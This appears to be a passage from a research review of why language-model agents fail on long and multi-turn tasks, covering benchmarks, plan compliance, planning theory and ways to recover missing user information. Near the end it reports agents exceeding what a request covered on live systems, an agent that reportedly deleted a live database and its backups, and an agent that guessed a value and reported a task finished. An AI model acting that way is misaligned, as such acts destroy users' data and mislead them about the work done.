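
| Domain | How tasks got longer | Where success collapsed | Success over all lengths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Breadth | At very low levels of extension | 24.1 |
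| Operating system | Depth | At later levels | 40.3 |
| Databases | Depth | At later levels | 36.9 |
| Simulated robot arms | Breadth | At the first increase | 42.2 |

The paper's text quantifies the collapse only for the robot arms. Over four increasing lengths, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4%, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. If the second length joined two of the shortest tasks, and the agents did each part as well as before, they would have succeeded about 86% and 93% of the time. They did much worse, so something about the combination made the parts harder. The samples are small, though. All eight percentages are consistent with 27 attempts per length, which would be nine tasks run three times.

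In the robot experiment, the model writes the complete list of movements before the simulator executes any of them, so this experiment also doesn't test the agent loop. The agent can't abandon its plan or ignore an observation, because it makes no decisions during execution. In one failed plan, the arm tries to grasp a second cube while still holding the first. That is a bad plan, although one could also say that the model lost track of what the gripper was holding while writing it.

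### What went wrong, and how far to trust the labels

HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories, which don't line up neatly with the four causes of the deleted backup.

| Category | What it covers | Corresponding cause |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The environment changes or a command fails, and the agent doesn't cope or notice | False picture |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | None of the four |
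| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | False picture |
| Planning error | The plan is bad, or the agent takes a wrong action despite a good plan | No good plan, or an abandoned one |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an earlier constraint, often one still in its context | Forgotten constraint |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | False picture |
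| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs has dropped out of its context | Forgotten constraint or false picture |

Wang and colleagues regard the last three as mostly specific to long tasks. They conclude that the mix of failures shifts towards planning and memory as tasks get longer, but the published breakdown is by domain and by model, not by length, so it can't show a shift. Planning errors made up more than half of the 1,995 failures, and memory limitation about 11%.

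The domains explain part of the pattern. Planning errors made up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms and 79.3% with databases, where the model mostly writes a plan or a query. The share was 74.9% on websites but only 36.7% for operating-system tasks, where misunderstood instructions (25.9%), the environment (17.3%) and memory limitation (15.1%) were also frequent causes. The causes also varied by model. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude had far more trouble with the environment (32.5%). A developer who read only the overall conclusion might therefore work on improving memory for a model when few of its failures come from memory.

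A language model assigned these labels. To check it, two experts labelled the same 40 failed trajectories, and their kappa was 0.61. The judge's kappa with one human annotator was 0.84, also on 40 trajectories. Oddly, the judge agreed with a person more than the two experts agreed with each other, most likely because the researchers calibrated it to one reading of the categories. If so, the lower figure is the better measure of how clear the categories are. Samples of 40 also make these estimates imprecise. If the experts would have agreed on 30% of cases by chance, the 95% interval around 0.61 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A category that covers one failure in fifty would probably appear at most once in such a sample, so the check provides almost no evidence about the rare labels.

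Some of the published examples show how hard the failure categories are to tell apart. In two traces of what looks like the same shopping task, the agent finds the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, browses video games without reporting it, and later returns to the orders page. One trace illustrates history error accumulation, while the commentary on the other attributes the failure to working memory. The judge found history error accumulation in about 0.1% of the operating-system failures, which would be a single run, and in no other domain. That rate is implausibly low for a failure that the researchers consider typical of long tasks, so the judge probably labelled the same events differently in most cases.

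HORIZON is good evidence that these two models failed much more often when researchers lengthened tasks the models could otherwise do, but it is weak evidence about why the failures increased.

### Measuring whether an agent follows its plan

Labels are easier to trust when they describe what an agent did and leave out why. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, took this approach with SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. Its instructions contain a plan with four phases:

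1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the new tests, and write more, to check the edit.

A program assigned each action to a phase. It counted running a project's existing tests as outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their agreement with the program was 0.99 on a measure similar to kappa.

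Let Φ be the set of planned phases and S the set of phases that occur in the trajectory. Three scores describe how well they match:

coverage = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

order = L / |Φ|

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

L is the largest number of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order. Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores.

An agent that writes a reproduction test before reading any code, then reads, patches and validates, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.91. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits without any test scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both coverage and order. Because only the first appearance of each phase counts, an agent that validates its patch, edits the code again and submits it untested can still score 1.

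Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model, on 497 real bug reports. Devstral-small covered the plan's phases in order but also took many steps outside it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models often left phases out or did them in the wrong order. Following the plan more closely was associated with success for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but there was no clear relationship for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini.

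### Removing, adding and repeating phases

The researchers then changed the plan by removing or adding phases. The table omits DeepSeek-R1 from the four rows for these changes because malformed tool calls ended many of its runs there. Such failures followed a simple request for a closing summary in 413 cases.

| Change to the plan | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | All four models fixed fewer, DeepSeek-R1 by far the most affected |
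| Reproduction removed | GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer |
| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini fell sharply, DeepSeek-V3 slightly |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 fell, the other two barely changed |
| Summary added at the end | Little change |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 went from 191 to 196, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed moderately fewer |
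| Plan repeated every five steps | All four models fixed more |

Even without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed much of the standard sequence, presumably because they had learned it in training. They reproduced bugs less often when given a plan that left out only the reproduction step than when given no plan, so they were responding to the plan, including what it omitted. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan.

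Adding sensible phases didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done worse when it ran existing tests at the start, perhaps because their long output led it into fixing the test environment instead of the bug. Devstral-small mostly ignored the instruction to patch first and kept reproducing bugs before editing.

Repeating the plan improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, but every model fixed more bugs. The reminders may have helped in ways the compliance scores don't measure, for example by bringing the agent back from an unrelated directory to the assigned bug.

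### When departing from the plan helped

Each model also failed to fix some bugs with a plan but fixed them without one: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Chance explains most of these cases. Only 4, 16, 4 and 7 of the bugs, respectively, had the same outcome in three runs with the standard plan.

In the cases the researchers read, the plan required a reproduction test, and the model wrote a faulty one and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. The correct patches may be less impressive than they seem, because the models could have seen the published fixes during training.

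GPT-5 mini's departures from the plan look more like judgement. It tended to skip reproduction when a bug was easy and the report already showed where the problem was, and kept closer to the plan on harder bugs. A compliance score can't show whether a step was skipped through judgement or carelessness. For the database agent, skipping a test transfer might be reasonable if the table has ten rows but reckless if it has ten million.

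The other main check used 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen. Compliance was 13% lower there on average. The agents often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation.

### How long a plan affects the next computation

Reminders would make sense if a plan lost its influence as the context filled up. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B while it played ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their method, replay pairing, works as follows:

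1. Before the agent's second action, ask it for a step-by-step plan, which then stays in its context.
2. Let it play on, and record its thoughts, actions and observations.
3. Make a copy of the history without the request and the plan, but with everything else unchanged.
4. Before each action, give the model both histories and compare its hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

If h₁ is the hidden state with the plan and h₂ the one without it, the contrast is

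contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a contrast of 0 means the plan makes no difference to the direction of the hidden state. Over 80 games and 15 layers, the average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. In 20 games with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068.

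Mehta and Datta explicitly reject the conclusion that the agent forgets its plan after one step. The comparison measures the effect of keeping the whole exchange, which also makes the history longer and shifts the position of everything after it. They didn't isolate the effect of the plan's content, which would require replacing the plan with unrelated text of the same length. The model in the comparison also never saw the plan and then lost it.

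Later thoughts can also repeat parts of the plan. An agent with a plan might write "I have the tomato, so next I should heat it", and this sentence appears in both histories. The copy that was supposed to lack the plan then contains part of it, which can lower the contrast even if the plan still guides every move.

Reasoning models make this worse because they restate their plans at length. Deleting the reasoning from only the copy makes the two histories differ for reasons unrelated to the plan. In a test with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the contrast at one layer was already 0.0199 before any plan existed. Deleting the reasoning from both histories removes that difference. But the researchers have only five of these pairs and no longer have the program that collected them, so they draw no conclusion about how much of the contrast the restated plans had hidden.

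In 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, a different reasoning model, the contrast grew during the episode to about 0.13. The rapid fall seen with the Llama models in short household games therefore does not hold for agents in general.

A separate test actually deleted old messages. Llama 3.1 70B solved 56.7% of 150 runs with its full history and 22.0% when the harness kept only the system prompt and the last four messages. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and adding reminders when a probe triggered them gave 24.7%. The researchers present these rates only as a description, because the policies kept different amounts of text and the records needed to calculate the uncertainty are gone. Still, we would expect this result if the agent mainly lacked the state of the task, since a plan to copy the remaining tables is of little use to an agent that can't see which tables it has copied.

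Repeating the plan also made almost no difference in another set of 30 household games, unlike in the coding experiments. Perhaps coding agents need reminders because their runs are longer and their plans include work they would otherwise skip, such as testing.

### Good steps that lead to a bad outcome

An agent may also fail because it never had a good plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning tends to produce this failure. On their account, an agent that reasons about one step at a time picks the action that looks best now:

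a = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

Here û(s, a) is a score for taking action a in state s, and it need not reflect what happens later. Deleting the backup may score well because it frees disk space at once, whereas keeping it is useful only if the transfer fails.

They prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad. Take two actions, a and b, where a has the higher score. Let a lead to a state with no further reward and b to a state where the next action earns M. The policy chooses a and gets 0, while the best policy gets M, which can be any number. Considering more options doesn't remove the problem. If the agent keeps the eight most promising partial routes, eight attractive dead ends are enough to push out the right one. Looking one move further ahead solves the two-action example, but not every case. For an agent that looks k steps ahead in an episode of H steps, some environments make it lose at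 least

R · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 21 and k = 3, the loss is 5R, because each reward comes just after the point where the agent stops looking.

The experiments used questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. The researchers gave it a section of the database that was certain to contain a route to the answer. They looked for traps, which are first moves with a high immediate score that make the answer unreachable or much more distant. They compared four ways of choosing moves:

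| Method | Chose a trap first (%) | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Keep several routes, ranked by immediate scores | 71.9 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Look two steps ahead | 23.6 | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 17.8 | 3.2 | 29.7 |

Their own method, FLARE, simulates several possible futures, has a language model rate them, takes only the best next action, and then starts again.

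The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap. The first result is good evidence that the first decision caused most of the difference between the methods. The second is less informative, since some traps rule out the answer by definition. The tasks are also short. Many questions need only one to four links, so the first move is a large part of the episode.

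The main weakness of the argument is its model of reasoning. The proof covers any policy that uses only immediate scores, but an agent can consider later consequences in its written thoughts without any special search method. For example, it might write, "if I delete the backup and the transfer fails, the data is gone." The paper's ALFWorld results also support this objection. An ordinary ReAct agent solved 61.3% of the tasks and FLARE raised this to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task out of the 200 tested. Wang and colleagues credit the trained model with partial lookahead, and so concede that reasoning can include planning. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that agents often choose short-sightedly when nothing in their method or training makes them consider later consequences.

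### Losing track of the state suddenly

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, instead attribute the failure to a limit on how much an agent can keep track of. Slightly beyond that limit, they argue, the agent's picture of the task collapses. They compare this to water, which looks much the same while it warms, until it boils.

The experiments used three simulated tasks, in which the agent had to move objects between rooms and containers, find a way through locked doors, or call tools that depended on each other's results. Each task was varied in the number of facts the agent had to track (state size) and the number of conditions an action depended on (state dependency). The agent kept a written record of the state. One model call read the record and chose an action, and another then updated the record. A program could therefore compare the record with the true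 state at every step.

In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. A finer scan showed that success dropped at a state size of about 14. State dependency also strongly affected success in the other tasks.

Song and Cai checked whether the agent's record or its actions failed first. They noted when the record's average accuracy over several steps fell below one half, and when the agent first attempted an action that was impossible in the true state. Among failed runs near the drop where both happened, the record failed first in 71% to 78% of cases, typically by two steps, and the action failed first in at most 3%. With Haiku in the object-moving task, average accuracy was 84% three steps before the first impossible action, then fell to 68%, 51% and 39%.

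This order fits their account, but the design favours this order because the agent chooses its actions from the record. The test also counts only impossible actions. Deleting a backup too early is possible, so the simulator's check would not flag the equivalent mistake.

The comparison with boiling is less convincing. Accumulated errors alone can make success fall steeply as tasks get harder, although Song and Cai argue that they would produce a gradual decline. Over 40 steps, lowering the accuracy of each step from 99.5% to 95% cuts the share of flawless runs from 82% to 13%. Song and Cai also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because success had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring settings in a pilot. They do not claim a phase transition in the strict physical sense, and they note that the limits may differ for other agents.

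The paper also reports that stronger models reach the limit later, but its figures don't support this. The drop came at a state size of 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o.

### Telling short-sightedness from a false picture

Both accounts predict that an agent will make plausible moves and then fail, so counting failures can't decide between them. They make different predictions about what would help. In the database migration, one could try the following changes:

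| Change | If the agent is short-sighted | If it has lost track of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Show it the true number of copied records before each action | It still deletes the backup to gain space | It waits for the transfer to finish |
| Let it simulate the next few steps from its own notes | It sees the danger and waits | It still deletes the backup, because its notes describe the transfer as complete |
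| Add many tables to track, but no tempting shortcuts | Little changes | It fails more often |
| Add a tempting shortcut, but keep the task small | It fails more often | Little changes |

None of these studies varied traps and state size separately while correcting the agent's picture of the state in half of the runs. The question-answering experiment comes closest to isolating short-sightedness, since the agent had the relevant facts and always had a route to the answer. Song and Cai measured the agent's picture of the state but never corrected it, so they show that the picture usually goes wrong before the action does, but not that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

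The file-archiving study by Mouseli and Moayedi included such a correction, the table of locks. It helped the models, but they still tried to move locked files. These remaining errors weren't obviously short-sighted either, because the rule against moving locked files applied immediately, so neither account explains them.

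## Tasks that the user reveals over several messages

In most of the experiments so far, the user stated the whole task in one message, and the agent could lose track of it over the many steps that followed. In ordinary use, people often leave out details at first. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a $40 kettle and mention only two messages later that they paid half with a gift card.

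When a task unfolds over many user turns, the agent may need information that only the user has, a difficulty that many steps alone do not add. The agent can call a tool to find out that a bank card has expired, but no tool returns a preference that the customer has told nobody. The agent has to ask, wait or guess. A guess stays in the context for later turns, and if the agent acts on it, it may spend the customer's money before the customer's next message.

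### Splitting complete instructions into parts

To measure this difficulty, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions that models could already follow and split them into parts. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. He gains a net 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting, one fact at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.

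The experiment worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o split and reworded each instruction, and the researchers checked and edited the result.
2. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one part per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best.
3. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no parts left.

Nobody told the models that more information was coming. The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, table captions and document summaries, and solving maths problems. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each format.

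Scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction, and every model did worse on every task. On tool calls, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3. Rewording explains little of this, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the parts came as a list in one message. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause the problem. Translation was an exception. The two models translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, presumably because a new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones.

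### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into two parts, using the scores from repeated runs of the same instruction. Aptitude A is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability U is the distance from a good run to a bad one:

A = 90th percentile

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model writes a caption ten times from a complete instruction and ten times from an instruction in parts.

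| | Ten scores, in order | Average | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| In parts | 30, 30, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 64 | 90 | 60 |

When a user reveals a task over several messages, the model's good runs are nearly as good as with complete instructions, but its bad runs are much worse. Laban and colleagues found the same pattern. Aptitude (performance in good runs) fell by 16% on average, while unreliability (the gap between good and bad runs) rose by 112%. For a typical instruction given in parts, that gap was about 50 points. Even when GPT-4o and the simulated user were both set to choose their most probable output, unreliability was about 30, compared with 2.8 for complete instructions.

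The split is less informative for tasks scored only as solved or failed, which include four of the six. If a model solves such a task in two to eight of ten runs, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so A and U are both 100. A fall from eight successes to two would change neither. For these tasks, pass^k is more sensitive to how often the model succeeds.

### Two explanations and a direct test

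Laban and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to early assumptions. A model guesses the details missing from a request, proposes a full solution, and keeps building on that solution after later messages contradict it. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the early answer may have been reasonable at the time.

The paper's best evidence is an experiment in which the user repeated every part of the task in one last message. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same parts in its first message. Both times, one message contained the whole task, so the earlier conversation must account for the 14-point difference.

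Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models read them. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to refund the card that paid for the kettle, and the customer replies, "It was a gift." The agent may take this as approval, although the customer meant that the card belongs to someone else. On this account, guessing is reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful, and the fault lies in misreading the replies. They write the probability of a response R to a conversation C as

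P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

where the sum runs over everything the user might intend, I. The first factor is how well the model carries out a known task and the second is how well it works out what the task is. They argue that only the second suffers in conversation.

In their experiment, a language model called the mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant sees only that request. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5 when the instructions came in parts and 72.6 when the mediator was added. With complete instructions, it averaged 91.1 over the four tasks. The paper gives this average as 92.7, which does not match its scores for the individual tasks. Forgetting seems to explain little of the drop. With GPT-4o-mini, a system for retrieving earlier facts raised the score only from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

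However, the mediator both interprets the user and removes the assistant's earlier replies from the assistant's context. One of its published rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore what the AI said, which would also make sense if early assumptions were the problem. Liu and colleagues also argue that no model can recover information the user has left out. This applies to the early messages but not to the last one, because by then the user has stated everything.

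Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed the user's messages from 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Splitting the instructions across messages, rather than giving them all at once, lowered scores by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest drop among the five models, and by 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, the largest.

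Removing the replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because an early draft of a program contains useful work. Among conversations that ended in a clear success or failure, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed anyway, since a model can answer differently when it tries again. But in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies helped much more than trying again with the replies left in. The method may also understate the harm from old replies, because a user's "yes" means little without the question it answers.

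The two explanations are compatible. A model can misread a reply as approval of its guess and then fail to drop the guess when a later message rules it out. Li and colleagues' results suggest that old replies cause much of the drop on tool calls but aren't the only cause, since most of the average drop remained without them.

### A model that teaches itself

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training can't close the gap on their own. But in *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) closed most of it by training, at least for small models on maths problems. Their method relies on models doing better when they see the whole task at once.

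First, the model practises on example conversations in which the right reply to an incomplete request is to wait or ask for a missing detail. Then a frozen copy of the original model acts as teacher and sees all the parts in one message. The student sees them one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. Once the student has every part, training moves its probabilities for each token of the answer towards the teacher's by minimising

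L = (1 / |Y|) · Σₜ D(pₜ, qₜ)

Y is the set of token positions in the answer, and pₜ and qₜ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token at position t. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much pₜ and qₜ differ and is 0 when they are identical.

| Model | All parts in one message, before training (% correct) | One part at a time, before | One part at a time, after |
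|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores, but training lowered the smallest model's own single-message score to 52.6. Learning to wait accounted for part of the improvement, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 55.6. The model then tended to put off answering too often, and the rest of the improvement came from using a teacher. When Llama 3.1 8B taught the 3B model by ordinary distillation, the 3B model got worse, so using a stronger teacher does not replace this method.

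After further training on 45 to 67 examples, the same models also improved on tool calls, from 27.9–45.0% correct to 65.5–89.0%. Some of that gain was unrelated to conversation. Phi-4 ended up well above its original single-message score of 67.3% because the extra examples taught it the strict format that the scoring program required.

### When the guess is an action

In these experiments, a premature tool call did little harm because it was only text. If the model wrote the wrong call, the user supplied another fact and the model could try again. Trying again is harder when an agent's call has already taken effect, for example by refunding the wrong card.

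*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Stripe, where their calls take effect. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needs a fact that only the user knows, such as a new time for a family dinner. A language model plays the user and answers direct questions but doesn't volunteer the fact. The simulated user may correct a wrong value that the agent mentions, but only if the agent hasn't yet acted on it or can still change what it did.

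The researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses, three times each. Although the agents had instructions to ask instead of guessing, 29.5% of attempts at these tasks ended without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. Most of the successes without a reply came from default choices that happened to be right, as when an agent picked the one playlist out of ten whose name sounded like house music. In 56% of a sample of 50 failures, the agent guessed instead of asking or ignored the user's answer.

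The models differed widely in how often they got a reply from the user. GPT-6 Astra got one in 96.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. But an agent can get a reply without asking a useful question. In a sample of 30 attempts in which Claude Fable 5 got a reply, its first message asked for the missing fact in 22. In some of the others, it guessed a value and reported that it had finished.

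The harness can also determine whether an agent asks the user for missing information. In a plain loop, Claude Opus 4.6 asked how large a customer's credit should be and correctly applied the user's figure of $300. In the OpenHands harness, it instead used the $100 figure from another customer's case. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for a missing fact in the plain loop, but in the OpenClaw harness it made more than 150 calls searching for something that only the user knew. OpenClaw's instructions encourage the agent to search before asking.

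These rates don't show how often agents guess in everyday use, because the annotators kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without help. The simulated user seems to have worked well, since reviewers found mistakes in only 3 of 100 conversations. By contrast, according to Yang and colleagues, τ²-bench found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulated user inherited from its predecessor, τ-bench. Some failures in older results may therefore be due to the simulated user rather than the agent.

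### Rules the user never mentions

Asking helps less when the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints made vague or left out. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear or missing, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

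No user answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked for something, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they left undone, but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. This is presumably because agents don't ask about constraints they don't know exist, such as a requirement to keep a backup.

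Coding agents often act on vague requests even when a mistake would be serious. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, most of them deliberately vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Agents were barely more hesitant when the request placed the action on a shared or live system. The researchers had switched off the usual permission prompts, which would have stopped some of these actions. They also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups.

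Training can make a model better at choosing between asking and acting, but it can also damage other abilities. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that it can't help. Their reward is larger when the model is more certain of right decisions than of wrong ones. Accuracy on these choices rose from 69.4% to 80.8%, and the rate of unsupported tool calls fell from 41.5% to 17.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same choices cut unsupported calls further, to 5.7%, but the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks fell from 52.0 to 22.8. The new reward avoided most of that loss, with a score of 49.6, but did not improve the model's performance on these longer tasks.
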